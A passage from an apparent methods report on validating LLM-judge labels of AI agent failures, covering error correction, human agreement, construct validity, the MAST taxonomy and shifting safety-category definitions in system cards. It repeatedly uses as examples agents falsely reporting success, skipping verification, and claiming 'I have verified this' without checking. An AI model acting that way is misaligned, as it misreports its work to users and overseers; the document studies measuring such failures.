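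Suppose both models give false reports in 10% of runs. The judge finds 90% of model A's false reports but only 60% of model B's, and it wrongly flags 3% of the clean runs from each. The team estimates a recall of 75% from an equal mix of both models' false reports and uses it for both:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Judge's rate | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Corrected with the shared recall and specificity | 12.1% | 7.9% |
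| Corrected with the shared average gap | 11.5% | 8.5% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction (third row) widens a false difference of 3.0 points to 4.2. Prediction-powered inference (last row) moves both rates by the same amount, so the difference stays at 3.0. Labeling more transcripts from the same mix would make these wrong estimates more precise but no closer to the truth.

The remedy is to have people label a random sample from each model and correct each model's rate separately. This multiplies the amount of human labeling, which may be why teams prefer to reuse one set of error rates. Teams should at least check whether recall and specificity differ between the models they want to rank. They also need to measure both again if they replace the judge.

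### An average can hide the least reliable labels

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label each episode in their coding sessions on six questions. To check it, two researchers independently labeled 100 episodes, with some extra ones for the questions that seldom applied, and then settled their disagreements. The judge matched the settled labels 82% of the time on average, but its accuracy varied widely:

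| Question | Two people agree | Judge matches settled label | One person would match settled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Cause | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Severity of damage | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Where the damage was | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Whether the problem was resolved | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Who resolved it | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The judge did worst on cause and severity, where the two people also agreed least. Tang and colleagues conclude that these questions are inherently hard. This is plausible for cause, since the log often shows that something went wrong but not why, and the judge answered "cannot determine" for 27% of all episodes.

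The last column is a better comparison for the judge than the second, because it estimates how often one person would match the settled labels. Those labels came from the same two people. When they agreed, both presumably matched the settled label, and when they disagreed, one of them usually would have. A person who agrees with a colleague 65% of the time would therefore match the settled label about 65% + 35%/2 = 82.5% of the time. Comparing only the first two columns would make the judge look better than people on most questions. The estimate favors people somewhat, because they helped to settle the labels, but on cause and severity the judge is far enough behind that difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

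The low accuracy on severity makes one of the study's main findings, that developers lost only effort or trust in 90.5% of episodes, much less certain than the average accuracy of 82% suggests. The judge disagreed with the settled severity label in 36% of the checked episodes. If it chose "effort or trust only" as often in this sample as in the full set, it gave another answer in only 9.5% of the sample. In at least 26% of the sample, then, it must have chosen "effort or trust only" where people had settled on something else. These episodes weren't necessarily more severe, because the other options include no harm at all.

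Breaking the task into steps may help with difficult labels. When Pitre and colleagues gave models a whole debate and asked them to assign labels directly, the results were weak and uneven, especially for the fine-grained codes. The models sometimes recognized broad categories but had trouble judging whether a later message had repaired an earlier mistake.

Their main pipeline instead had a model summarize each debate with evidence, propose short descriptions of the errors, and only then match the descriptions to codes. Compared with settled human labels, it had a micro-averaged F1 of 0.91 on the broad categories and 0.84 on the fine-grained codes. Micro-averaged F1 combines precision and recall over all labels, so common codes count for more.

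A few broad categories appear in nearly every failed debate. For example, the pipeline found failures to recover from errors in 94.9% of them. If the human labels have similar rates, a judge that marked the five most common categories every time, without reading the debates, would score about 0.77. The pipeline's score of 0.91 is clearly better, but it doesn't show that the pipeline recognizes rare failures. Pitre and colleagues also developed the taxonomy with this pipeline, which may have given it an advantage over models given the codes for the first time.

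### Why agreement with a model can't replace agreement between people

A team short of time may have one person label the transcripts, have a model label them too, and report the κ between them as the reliability of the codebook. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, keep the two kinds of agreement separate. They collected failures of AI agents from research papers and from discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub. One person and the model DeepSeek-V3.1 labeled the full collection. A second person then labeled a sample without seeing any earlier labels. These are the κ values for the type of failure:

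| Source | Person and model | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Research papers | 0.72 | 0.72 |

For the GitHub failures, the person agreed with the model much better (0.81) than with another person (0.65). The two figures cover different numbers of cases, but the second person labeled 150 GitHub failures, which gives the 0.65 an approximate 95% interval of 0.57 to 0.73, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Reporting only the 0.81 would make the codebook seem to work better than it did.

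One possible reason is that the model wasn't an independent reader. Li and colleagues used model suggestions and keyword searches to propose candidate labels, which may have influenced the person. A similar problem arises whenever the person who labels the transcripts also writes the judge's prompt. If Ana wrote the prompt and chose the examples, the judge might learn to mark every repeated command, as she does. Their κ would then be high because the prompt had captured Ana's reading of the codebook, even though Ben could read the same codebook differently.

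Agreement with a model can also understate how consistently people can apply a concept. Beesetty's two reviewers agreed with each other far more than either did with the model judge, so a κ between one reviewer and the judge would have made the concept look unusable.

Li and colleagues therefore call the person–model figures auxiliary evidence and base their claim of human reliability on the blind sample. Other teams can do the same with little extra work, since the second person needs to label only a sample. The κ between people measures how consistently they apply the codebook, and the judge's recall and specificity against settled human labels measure how well it can replace them in labeling.

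## Testing whether the labels measure the failures they name

Coders who agree on every case of "repeats steps" may still be counting sensible reruns. A team that reports these cases as wasted effort also needs evidence that the repetition was pointless.

Psychologists faced the same problem with traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) recommended combining several kinds of evidence when no available standard is good enough to check a test against. Such evidence includes whether groups that should differ on the test do differ, whether its scores correlate with those of related tests, and how the scores respond to an intervention.

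Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. He counted any coding of observed behavior as a score, so his argument applies to failure labels. For example, the same labels can be valid evidence that agents repeat steps but poor evidence that they waste effort.

### What evidence a validity claim needs

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from political science that divides measurement into four levels. For false reports of success, the first level is the broad idea of an agent misleading its user. The second is an explicit definition, the third is the tools that apply it, such as the codebook and the judge's prompt, and the fourth is the resulting labels and rates. Separating the levels helps a team see what it is arguing about. For example, users can discuss whether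 the definition should cover messages that are literally true but misleading, and they don't need to see a prompt to do so. Whether the judge overlooks false reports in long summaries is a separate question about the tools.

Jacobs and Wallach (2021) warn in *Measurement and Fairness* that people often treat a measure as if it were the concept, which makes any mismatch between the two hard to notice. One of their examples is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit that calculated monthly income by adding up the wages a claimant received within a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The measure was perfectly reliable, because a computer does this sum the same way every time, but it overstated such claimants' monthly income.

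For a failure code, the evidence falls into roughly five kinds:

| Evidence | What the team needs to know | A check for "false report of success" |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the code takes in every form of the failure and nothing else | Read unmarked transcripts for misleading reports that the definition misses |
| Separation | Whether the code picks out different cases from similar codes | Compare it with "skipped check" on the same transcripts |
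| Independent agreement | Whether another method finds the same cases | Rerun the tests and compare the results with the agent's message |
| Stability | Whether an equally reasonable procedure gives a similar rate | Change the order of the codes in the prompt |
| Usefulness | Whether the label helps with the decision at hand | See whether a fix works better on runs that have the label |

A measure can leave out part of a concept and, at the same time, pick up something else. Messick calls the first threat construct underrepresentation and the second construct-irrelevant variance. A judge that looks for the words "tests pass" would miss "everything works now" and wrongly count "this should make the tests pass".

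Rerunning the tests gives strong evidence because the result doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. A second model given the same transcript and prompt could easily repeat the first model's mistake. Few codes have a check as good as rerunning tests. Cronbach and Meehl advise researchers to estimate how valid a measure is instead of declaring it valid.

### When the order of the tests decides the result

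Beesetty applied most of these checks to Compositional Collapse, a failure in which a model notices a required part of a problem and then drops or misapplies it. He gave twelve models 22 word problems, in eleven languages overall. The problems were versions of only eight basic problems with different numbers. After he removed 60 records with technical faults, 2,316 answers remained, and 1,546 of them were wrong.

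The judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, looked separately for evidence of three failures and had to quote any it found. Besides Collapse, the failures were Reasoning Drift, in which the early steps are correct and a later error spreads, and Format Instability, in which the answer breaks a required layout. A simple program then went through the three failures in a fixed order, starting with Collapse, and gave each wrong answer the first label that had any evidence. Collapse was the most common failure in every model.

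However, 775 of the 1,546 wrong answers (50.1%) had evidence of more than one failure, nearly always Collapse and Drift together. The definitions make this likely because a single mistake can meet both. For example, an answer that correctly states a discount but later does not subtract it has dropped a required part of the problem and made a late error after correct early steps.

When Beesetty checked for Drift first, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible orders, Collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4% (answers with evidence for Collapse alone) to 76.4% (all answers with any evidence for it).

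The order can also reverse a comparison between models. In this table, the figures marked "about" follow from the published shares and overlaps:

| Model | Collapse share, Collapse checked first | Collapse share, Drift checked first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.5% | 51.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | about 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.0% | about 11% |
| Neural-Chat-7b | 90.2% | about 18% |

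Neural-Chat-7b looks far more prone to Collapse than Claude Sonnet 5 in the first column and far less prone in the second, though the judge's evidence is the same in both. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model for which Collapse ranked first in both columns. Its answers had the least overlap, perhaps because its errors were clearer or because it was judging its own work.

Weak models account for part of the overlap. Four of the twelve models solved fewer than 10% of the problems and produced almost half of the wrong answers. Among the other eight, 38.7% of wrong answers had evidence for more than one failure. That is still enough overlap to change the results.

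Beesetty withdrew his claim about the most common failure and reported the share of each model's wrong answers that had any evidence for Collapse, which ranged from 50.0% to 90.2%. These figures don't depend on the order, but they do depend on whether the judge's evidence was sound.

### Was the concept at fault, or the prompt?

To find out, Beesetty had native speakers of the eleven languages, one per language, review a total of 179 answers. The reviewers saw neither the name of the code nor the judge's verdict. They agreed with the judge almost perfectly on whether the final answer was correct (κ = 0.932), but barely more than chance would predict on whether the 142 wrong answers showed Collapse (κ = 0.093).

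To check whether the concept was too vague, Beesetty recruited a second native speaker for each language to read the 142 wrong answers independently. These second readers marked 21 as "Unclear". He also gave the judge model the 142 answers again, with the reviewers' instructions in place of its original prompt. The re-prompted judge also marked some answers "Unclear", which left 106 for the comparisons that include it.

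| Who is compared | Answers | κ on Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| First and second reviewers | 121 | 0.659 |
| First reviewers and original judge | 121 | 0.074 |
| Second reviewers and original judge | 121 | 0.094 |
| Second reviewers and original judge | 106 | 0.147 |
| Second reviewers and judge with their instructions | 106 | 0.636 |
| The judge with each set of instructions | 106 | 0.197 |

The same model agreed much better with people than with itself under the earlier prompt. This is good evidence that the original instructions, rather than the model's ability or the concept, caused most of the disagreement.

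*Neither Valid nor Reliable? (2025)*, which applies measurement theory to judge models, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. The two groups of reviewers disagreed almost equally in both directions. Only the first group labeled 9 of the answers Collapse, and only the second group labeled another 11 that way. The original judge's disagreements with the first group went mostly in one direction, 56 to 14. Coding more answers with the same prompt would not have removed that bias.

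The original prompt differed from the reviewers' instructions in four ways. It told the judge to count parts of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the reviewers counted only those the model had noticed. It asked for evidence of every failure, which may have encouraged the judge to find failures. It had no worked example, and it told the judge to compare the answer with the answer key. Beesetty changed all four at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Removing "or invented" also narrowed the definition, so the experiment changed what the judge was asked to count as well as how it applied the definition.

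Both groups of reviewers, and the judge on its second attempt, may have agreed because they all read the same example and it led them to the same narrow reading. Leaving out the unclear answers also raises the agreement between reviewers. If every "Unclear" counted as a yes, their κ would fall from 0.659 to 0.467, which is still far above the original judge's agreement with either group.

A second model would have been a poor substitute for the second group of people. Using the original prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the original judge at κ = 0.333 on the 121 answers, but with the reviewers at no more than 0.09. Comparing only the two models would not have revealed that both differed from people in the same direction.

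### Tracing the excess to the test questions

On the 142 wrong answers, the original judge found Collapse in 66.2% and the first reviewers in 36.6%, or 1.81 times as often. This looks like a general tendency to over-report the failure. Beesetty split the figures by language and then by problem, and most of the excess came from one pair of problems:

| Wrong answers | Judge | First reviewers | Ratio |
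|---|---|---|---|
| All 142 | 66.2% | 36.6% | 1.81 |
| 57 answers to the two puppy problems | 80.7% | 19.3% | 4.18 |
| The other 85 | 56.5% | 48.2% | 1.17 |

These were the problems whose Bengali and Chinese versions omitted the words about spotted puppies. An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation had missed the omission because the omitted words contained no number. The same check caught an error in a Chinese version of another problem, which changed the number of vacant apartments from 40 to 500.

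The missing words explain much of the excess, but not all. On the versions of the puppy problems with the clause intact, the judge still found Collapse in 76.0% of wrong answers, while the reviewers found it in 28.0%. But there were only 25 of these wrong answers, and 21 were in Telugu, which Beesetty reviewed himself in the first round.

Removing both problems also barely improved agreement on individual answers (κ rose to 0.180). The judge and the reviewers applied the label at similar rates on the other 85 answers, but often to different ones. Similar overall rates are therefore weak evidence that a judge recognizes a failure.

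Each language had one reviewer per round, so a strict reviewer would look the same as a real difference between languages. Eight basic problems, one failure and one original prompt are too few to show how often other taxonomies have these faults. Beesetty also had too few human labels per model to test whether the judge ranked the models wrongly. Still, he found the faults with inexpensive checks, and any team can rerun its labeling in another order or identify which transcripts account for the gap between the judge's labels and people's.

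### Do MAST's codes pick out different failures?

There is some evidence that MAST's labels distinguish between different failures. Cemri and colleagues calculated how strongly the labels correlate across transcripts, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that two labels always appear together. The three broad categories correlated at 0.17 to 0.32, and the researchers take these low values as a sign that the categories capture different aspects of failure. The highest correlation among the 14 codes was 0.63.

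These figures are reassuring about the broad categories, but a correlation can't settle whether two codes are distinct. Skipped tests and false reports are different failures, even though they may often occur together because agents hide what they skipped. Conversely, two labels can have a low correlation even though they name the same behavior, if a judge calls it "incomplete verification" in some runs and "incorrect verification" in others.

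A better check compares labels across both codes and coders, which gives what Messick calls convergent and discriminant evidence. Suppose the judge's "false report" labels correlate at 0.50 with people's "false report" labels, and at 0.63 with the judge's own "skipped check" labels. The judge's "false report" label would then be a better guide to whether the judge had also marked a skipped check than to whether people had marked a false report.

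Codes for serious failures should also be more common in failed runs. Cemri and colleagues tested this on ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. They sensibly hid each run's outcome from the judge, since revealing that a run had failed could make the judge more likely to find fault. Their percentages are consistent with 10 successful and 20 failed runs for ChatDev, and 12 and 18 for MetaGPT. If those counts are right, the judge assigned about 1.0 codes per successful ChatDev run and 1.35 per failed one, compared with about 1.1 and 1.3 for MetaGPT.

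The codes are therefore only weakly associated with failure. In MetaGPT, ignoring the task's requirements was twice as common in successful runs (33.3%) as in failed ones (16.7%). Cemri and colleagues describe withholding information as a critical failure because it appeared only in failed runs, but it seems to have appeared in just one run in each system. Even if it were equally common in successful runs, there would be about a 30% chance of finding no cases in 22 of them.

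### Why a successful fix doesn't confirm the diagnosis

Developers often want to know whether a label points to something they can repair. Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev in two ways and measured its success on 32 programming tasks:

| Version | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 8 |
| New prompts | 34.4% | 11 |
| New workflow | 40.6% | 13 |

The new prompts addressed a problem the researchers had seen in transcripts, where one agent ended a discussion before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. This counts as disobeying a role in MAST. The new workflow let the agents go back and revise the program until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that they had dealt with every review.

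The gains of 9.4 and 15.6 points are encouraging, but they amount to three and five more solved tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the same changes added only 0.7 and 1.9 points. Similar changes to a mathematics system had mixed results. Better prompts helped with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while a new arrangement of agents clearly helped only with GPT-4o.

Even a large gain wouldn't show that the labeled failure was the cause. The new prompts stopped junior agents from ending discussions, but they also told the reviewing agents to check unusual cases, and either instruction could have produced the improvement. The judge never marked an agent for disobeying its role in the roughly 30 ChatDev runs that Cemri and colleagues compared by outcome. It may have missed some cases, but if the failure is that rare, preventing it is unlikely to explain three extra solved tasks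 out of 32.

The new workflow gave agents more chances to revise their programs, which could help regardless of what was wrong with the first attempt. There are also several explanations for its 15.6-point gain. The main text of the MAST paper attributes it to an added check of the task's overall objective, while the appendix describes repeated reviews, which could be the same change described differently. But Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, cite the figure as the largest gain that manual changes such as prompt engineering achieved for memory-related failures.

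Cemri and colleagues report that both changes reduced marks across the failure codes. A general improvement would explain this at least as well as a fix for one specific fault. The number of marks can also fall without any improvement. For example, an agent told to write "I have verified this" after every task might receive fewer marks for missing verification even if it checked nothing. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about coaching, which may raise a pupil's test score without improving their schoolwork.

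A more convincing test would predict in advance which runs the fix should help. Suppose 50 failed runs have the label and 50 don't, and the team repeats all 100 tasks with and without the fix:

| | Extra tasks solved, runs with the label | Extra tasks solved, runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| The fix works where the label predicts | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| The fix works equally well everywhere | 12 of 50 | 13 of 50 |

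Both fixes lead to 25 more solved tasks, but only the first result suggests that the label helps a developer choose a repair. Even that result wouldn't prove that the label names the cause, because the labeled runs might differ in other ways, such as being longer.

The team also needs a comparison that gives the agent the same extra help without the supposed remedy. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) included one in its test of ARIA, a learned rule for deciding when a cheaper model should consult a stronger one. On a set of real software bugs, the cheaper model solved 18.0% of tasks alone, 28.0% when it consulted the stronger model at random moments, and 48.0% when ARIA chose the moments. The number of consultations was nearly as high with random timing as with ARIA, so most of the gain depended on when the model got advice, which a comparison with the cheaper model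 alone couldn't have shown.

### Carrying a taxonomy to a new system

Wallach and colleagues argue that a measure shown to be valid in one context may not be valid in another, so researchers have to check it again. MAST's κ of 0.79 on unseen systems measures how well people agreed on the labels. They could agree just as well on a label that means something different in the new setting, so the κ doesn't replace another validity check.

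The label "step repetition" can mark behavior that isn't a failure. Sebin and colleagues applied MAST to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in IT systems, and found repetition in more than 90% of the model Kimi-K2's successful runs. They explain that an agent may need to query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is stabilizing.

Sebin and colleagues also widen MAST's second category, which covers failures in how agents interact with each other, to include how agents interact with their environment. This makes sense for their agent, but rates under the wider definition aren't comparable with MAST's. It is also unclear how developers should use the results, because they call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure across all their models but also list it among the failures from which agents can recover. They report no human check of the labels,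 so readers can't tell how much of this comes from the judge.

Sowietzki and colleagues used a judge model to choose a primary MAST code for each of more than 1,600 failed runs. To check the labels, people reviewed 40 of the runs, and they chose the same code as the judge in 35 (87.5%). For comparison, Sowietzki and colleagues cite the 94% accuracy and κ of 0.77 that MAST's team reported for its own judge.

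That comparison is less useful than it looks. The 94% covers separate yes-or-no decisions on 14 codes, most of them easy negatives, while the 87.5% covers the choice of one code per run. The judge model and the systems were also different. The new check is much better evidence about the new labels, and it shows that agreement varied with the setup:

| Setup | Same primary code |
|---|---|
| Cheaper model alone | 10 of 10 |
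| Advice at every opportunity | 10 of 10 |
| Stronger model alone | 8 of 10 |
| ARIA | 7 of 10 |

Most of the disagreements involved "ignored another agent's input" and "incorrect verification", and the study's conclusions rely heavily on both labels. On the software bugs, verification failures were the primary failure in 86% of failed runs by the cheaper model alone. Under ARIA, that share was 34%, while ignored input rose to 58%. Sowietzki and colleagues conclude that better-timed advice removes one bottleneck and exposes another: the cheaper model doesn't always act on the advice.

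Their reviewers found good support for part of this. In every run they checked whose final advice warned that the work was off track, the cheaper model received the warning, changed nothing and declared the task done. But a model that declares unfinished work done has also failed to verify it, so without an advisor the same behavior would probably have counted as incorrect verification.

Some of the change may therefore come from relabeling. The published percentages imply that verification failures fell from about 105 to 26 over 150 attempts, a drop of about three quarters. Adding ARIA's roughly 45 cases of ignored input to its 26 verification failures gives about 71, a drop of about a third. ARIA still solved many more tasks, but the improvement in verification could be much smaller than the labeled counts imply.

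Some codes can't occur in certain systems. Sowietzki and colleagues point out that several of MAST's codes require communication between agents, and a model can't ignore advice it never receives. When they let the system's coordinating model decide when to request advice, it requested advice 0.41 times per task on average, and ignored input was never the primary failure. When the system consulted at every opportunity, up to ten times per task, ignored input was the primary failure in 71% of failed runs. The first setup may have had no such primary failures mainly because it offered few chances for them.

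For the same reason, the newer study's higher rate of ignored input (17.3%, against 1.9% in MAST's data) is weak evidence about which models ignore input less often. The percentages also seem to have different denominators, since MAST's is a share of all marks and the newer one appears to be the share of failed runs with ignored input as their primary code. A more informative measure would be the number of times a model ignored input divided by the number of times it received any.

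A team that adopts an existing taxonomy should first mark the codes that can't apply to its system as "not applicable", because a zero would look like good performance. It should then have people label new transcripts from each setup it plans to compare. Ten transcripts per setup can expose a serious problem, but they give an imprecise estimate of agreement. The 95% interval for ARIA's seven out of ten runs from about 35% to 93%. Estimating agreement of around 70% to within ten percentage points would take about 80 transcripts per setup.

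## When the categories change between model versions

Teams that test every new model usually revise their codebook, because new models fail in new ways and old definitions turn out to be vague. After a revision, new rates may no longer be comparable with earlier ones. If the rate of false reports drops from 30% to 22% just after the team rewrites the definition, the model may have improved, or the new definition may cover fewer cases. Taxonomy drift is a change over time in the codes, their definitions or their application that alters what a reported rate means. Criteria drift is a shift in a coder's judgment during the work, but a team revises its codebook on purpose and can plan for the consequences.

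### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example | What happens to the old rates |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | "Skipped check" becomes "omitted check" | They stay valid if the team documents the new name |
| Merging | "Deletes unrelated files" and "edits unrelated files" become "changes unrelated files" | The team can recalculate them from the labels on each transcript |
| Splitting | "False report of success" becomes "false claim" and "misleading claim" | Someone has to recode the transcripts that had the old code |
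| Moving a boundary | "Repeats steps" no longer covers a justified retry | Someone has to code a sample of transcripts under both definitions |

To calculate the rate for a merged category, a team needs the labels on each transcript, not just the two published rates, because a transcript can have both failures. Suppose that, in a set of transcripts, an agent deletes unrelated files in 10% of them and edits unrelated files in 8% of them. The merged rate is 10% if every transcript with an edit also has a deletion, and 18% if no transcript has both. If 5% of transcripts have both, the merged rate is 10 + 8 − 5 = 13%.

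If the team instead measured the two failures on separate sets of transcripts, pooling the sets would average the two rates, so the merged rate would lie between 8% and 10%. Readers therefore need to know whether the team applied both old codes to the same transcripts.

Splitting a category requires recoding because the old label doesn't record which new code applies. If the new codes together cover exactly what the old one did, usually only the transcripts with the old code need to be reread.

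A shift in a code's definition is the easiest change to miss, because the code often keeps its name and the table looks continuous. If the definition only became narrower, the team can recheck the transcripts that had the code. If it became wider, the team has to look for new cases in the transcripts that didn't have the code, and there are usually many more of those. Many rewrites narrow a definition in some ways and widen it in others.

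### OpenAI's merged and renamed categories

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, with each major model. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), OpenAI announced two changes to its categories of disallowed content. It merged "hate" and "harassment" into a single evaluation to remove overlaps, and it renamed "violence" to "gore".

The new name is an improvement, because a reader could easily have misunderstood a score for "violence". The evaluation covers only graphic or gratuitously gory content, and help with violent acts has its own category. OpenAI states that the underlying evaluation stayed the same.

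A renaming and a merger should leave most of the table comparable with earlier ones. The results for one older model, GPT-5.1 Instant, suggest otherwise. They appear in the May card, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) from March, and in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) from November. OpenAI reports the share of outputs that complied with its policies, and this table shows the share that didn't:

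| Category | November 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 10.3% | 4.1% | 7.7%, including harassment |
| Harassment | 16.4% | not listed | merged into hate |
| Violence, later gore | 6.2% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 14.7% | 34.4% | 9.3% |
| Sexual content | 8.3% | 7.0% | 6.8% |

The March card uses the name "graphic violence or physical injury", which presumably refers to the same evaluation as "violence" and "gore".

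The announced changes explain little of this movement. The failure rate for nonviolent illicit behavior more than doubled and then fell below its starting point, although OpenAI didn't merge that category with any other. The failure rate for hate fell by more than half between November and March, before OpenAI announced the merger.

One possible cause is that the model itself changed. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and "may vary slightly" from the values at launch. In the web edition of the March card, OpenAI specifies that its GPT-5.3 Instant results come from the version shipped on February 26.

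OpenAI probably updated GPT-5.3 Instant or its settings between the March and May cards. On HealthBench, a test that uses conversations about health, the model's answers averaged 2,140 characters in the March card and 1,724 in the May card. A new grading method wouldn't shorten the answers, and the average for GPT-5.2 Instant barely changed (2,101 and 2,145).

The tests can change too. In its card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI says that it continually improves its evaluations and categories for disallowed content. HealthBench is again an example. GPT-5.2 Instant's score, unadjusted for length, fell from 55.4 to 51.5 when OpenAI moved to an updated version of the test and recalculated earlier models' scores. The model's answers were about as long as before.

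A comparison across cards can therefore be badly wrong. Comparing GPT-5.1 Instant's March figure for nonviolent illicit behavior (34.4%) with GPT-5.5 Instant's May figure (4.3%) would suggest an improvement of 30 points. Within the May card, the improvement is 5 points, from 9.3% to 4.3%. Rankings can also change between cards. On gore, GPT-5.2 Instant did better than GPT-5.3 Instant in March (14.8% against 21.9%) and worse in May (23.4% against 13.3%).

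The models in the May table can still be compared with each other, because OpenAI ran all four under the new categories. OpenAI also used an exact McNemar test to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant. This test uses only the conversations where one model failed and the other didn't. If there were 20 such conversations, and the newer model failed in 15 of them, the p-value would be the probability that 20 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven. That probability is about 4%, which most researchers would call statistically significant. The test requires results from both models on the same conversations, so it can't be used on scores from two cards with different test sets.

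By this test, GPT-5.5 Instant failed significantly more often on gore (29.7%, up from 13.3%) and sexual content (19.4%, up from 14.3%). Its failure rate on the merged hate category also rose, from 9.6% to 17.3%, but OpenAI didn't find that change significant.

If the rise in the hate category is real, readers can't tell because of the merger whether the model became worse at handling hateful content, harassment or both. OpenAI could have avoided this by reporting the two old rates beside the merged one for one release.

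An earlier revision did more damage, because it left readers unable to check whether OpenAI had fixed two problems it had named. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from August, reported a statistically significant regression in "hate/threatening" and promised improvements, particularly in that category and in "sexual/exploitative". The November card lists neither category. It does show that the newer model did better on hate in general, with a failure rate of 10.3% for GPT-5.1 Instant compared with 26% for an August version of GPT-5 Instant.

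### Why MAST's percentages moved

MAST also changed between versions of its paper. Cemri and colleagues renamed the first category from "specification issues" to "system design issues" and enlarged their collection from about 200 transcripts to 1,642. Adding up the published shares of the 14 codes gives the later figures here:

| Category | About 200 transcripts | 1,642 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
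| Specification issues, later system design issues | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| Task verification | 21.3% | 23.5% |

The figures don't support the conclusion that system design had become a bigger problem and coordination between agents a smaller one, because at least four other things could have changed them.

The mix of systems changed a great deal. The later collection of 1,642 transcripts includes 210 that people also labeled, 30 from each of seven systems. If the original collection was balanced like those 210, the combined share from HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus fell from about 43% to 5.5%. On the same assumption, the share from ChatDev and MetaGPT, the two simulated software companies, grew from about 29% to 46%, and the share from AG2, which mostly solves mathematics problems, grew from about 14% to 36%.

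These systems fail in different ways. Cemri and colleagues found that AppWorld often stopped too early and OpenManus tended to repeat steps. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had at least 60% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories but 1.56 times as many in verification. Changing the mix of systems would therefore change the overall share of failures in each category, even if each system behaved the same.

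The language models inside the systems changed too. The collection now has 400 transcripts from runs with Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, two models that don't appear among the 210. This probably matters because Cemri and colleagues found that MetaGPT made 39% fewer system design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The labeling is another possible cause. Only the judge model labeled 1,432 of the 1,642 transcripts, and it makes mistakes at different rates from people. Renaming the category would be harmless if it kept the same codes and definitions, but even a small change in a definition could change which failures the category includes.

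Chance could also explain the shift. If the original transcripts had about two marks each, the original shares came from roughly 400 marks. The 95% interval for 41.8% would then be about 37% to 47%, and all three later shares fall inside the intervals for the original shares. The true intervals are probably wider, because several marks can come from one transcript.

These figures are also shares of all marks, not rates per transcript, so system design failures could have gained share while becoming rarer.

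The judge later labeled the 210 transcripts too, so part of this can be fixed. Comparing those labels with the judge's labels on the other 1,432 would show the effect of the new material, and comparing them with people's labels on the same 210 would show the effect of the labeling. Until somebody does both, we can't attribute the difference between the two sets of percentages to any one cause.

### A benchmark that changed everything at once

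MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, revised its safety benchmark more openly. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) presented 13 hazard categories, 7 of which had tests. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presented version 1.0, which has 12 categories and tests each with 1,000 official prompts.

Version 1.0 also dropped the typical users that version 0.5 had simulated, leaving only malicious and vulnerable ones, some of whom know a few simple tricks for getting around safeguards. According to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024), version 0.5 used Meta's Llama Guard model to judge the answers. Version 1.0 uses several judge models together, and MLCommons keeps their details secret so that developers can't use the judges to filter a model's answers and earn a perfect score.

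The scale is also different. AIwire reports that most ratings in version 0.5 were relative to the best public models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A model's rating on such a scale can fall just because better models come out.

Comparing a model's rating under version 0.5 with another's grade under version 1.0 is therefore meaningless. Losing the comparison did little harm, since version 0.5 was a proof of concept that few people would have used to track progress. Anyone who wants a trend would have to run the same models through both versions.

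In version 1.0, human annotators decide only whether a response is unacceptable under any of the categories, and they don't have to say which. This should make future revisions easier, because if MLCommons moved some content from one existing category to another, the overall rate of unacceptable responses to the same prompts would stay the same. But nobody could use those labels to recalculate the rate for each category, because a response to a question about weapons might have been judged unacceptable for revealing somebody's address.

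Adding a hazard such as bias, which MLCommons has explored, would still change the overall rate, because responses that used to be acceptable could now fail. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, describes version 1.1 as also having twelve categories, but the definitions may differ.

### How Anthropic keeps its comparisons usable

Anthropic often revises its tests and reruns older models on the new versions so that it can compare results. In its automated behavioral audit, one AI model puts the model under test through simulated scenarios, and a judge model scores the transcripts for behaviors such as deception and flattery. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) states that the company updates the grading criteria for every generation of models. Since the previous card, Anthropic had revised many scenarios and metrics and replaced the model that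 runs the scenarios. It then used the same scenarios, judge and instructions to evaluate every model in the comparison.

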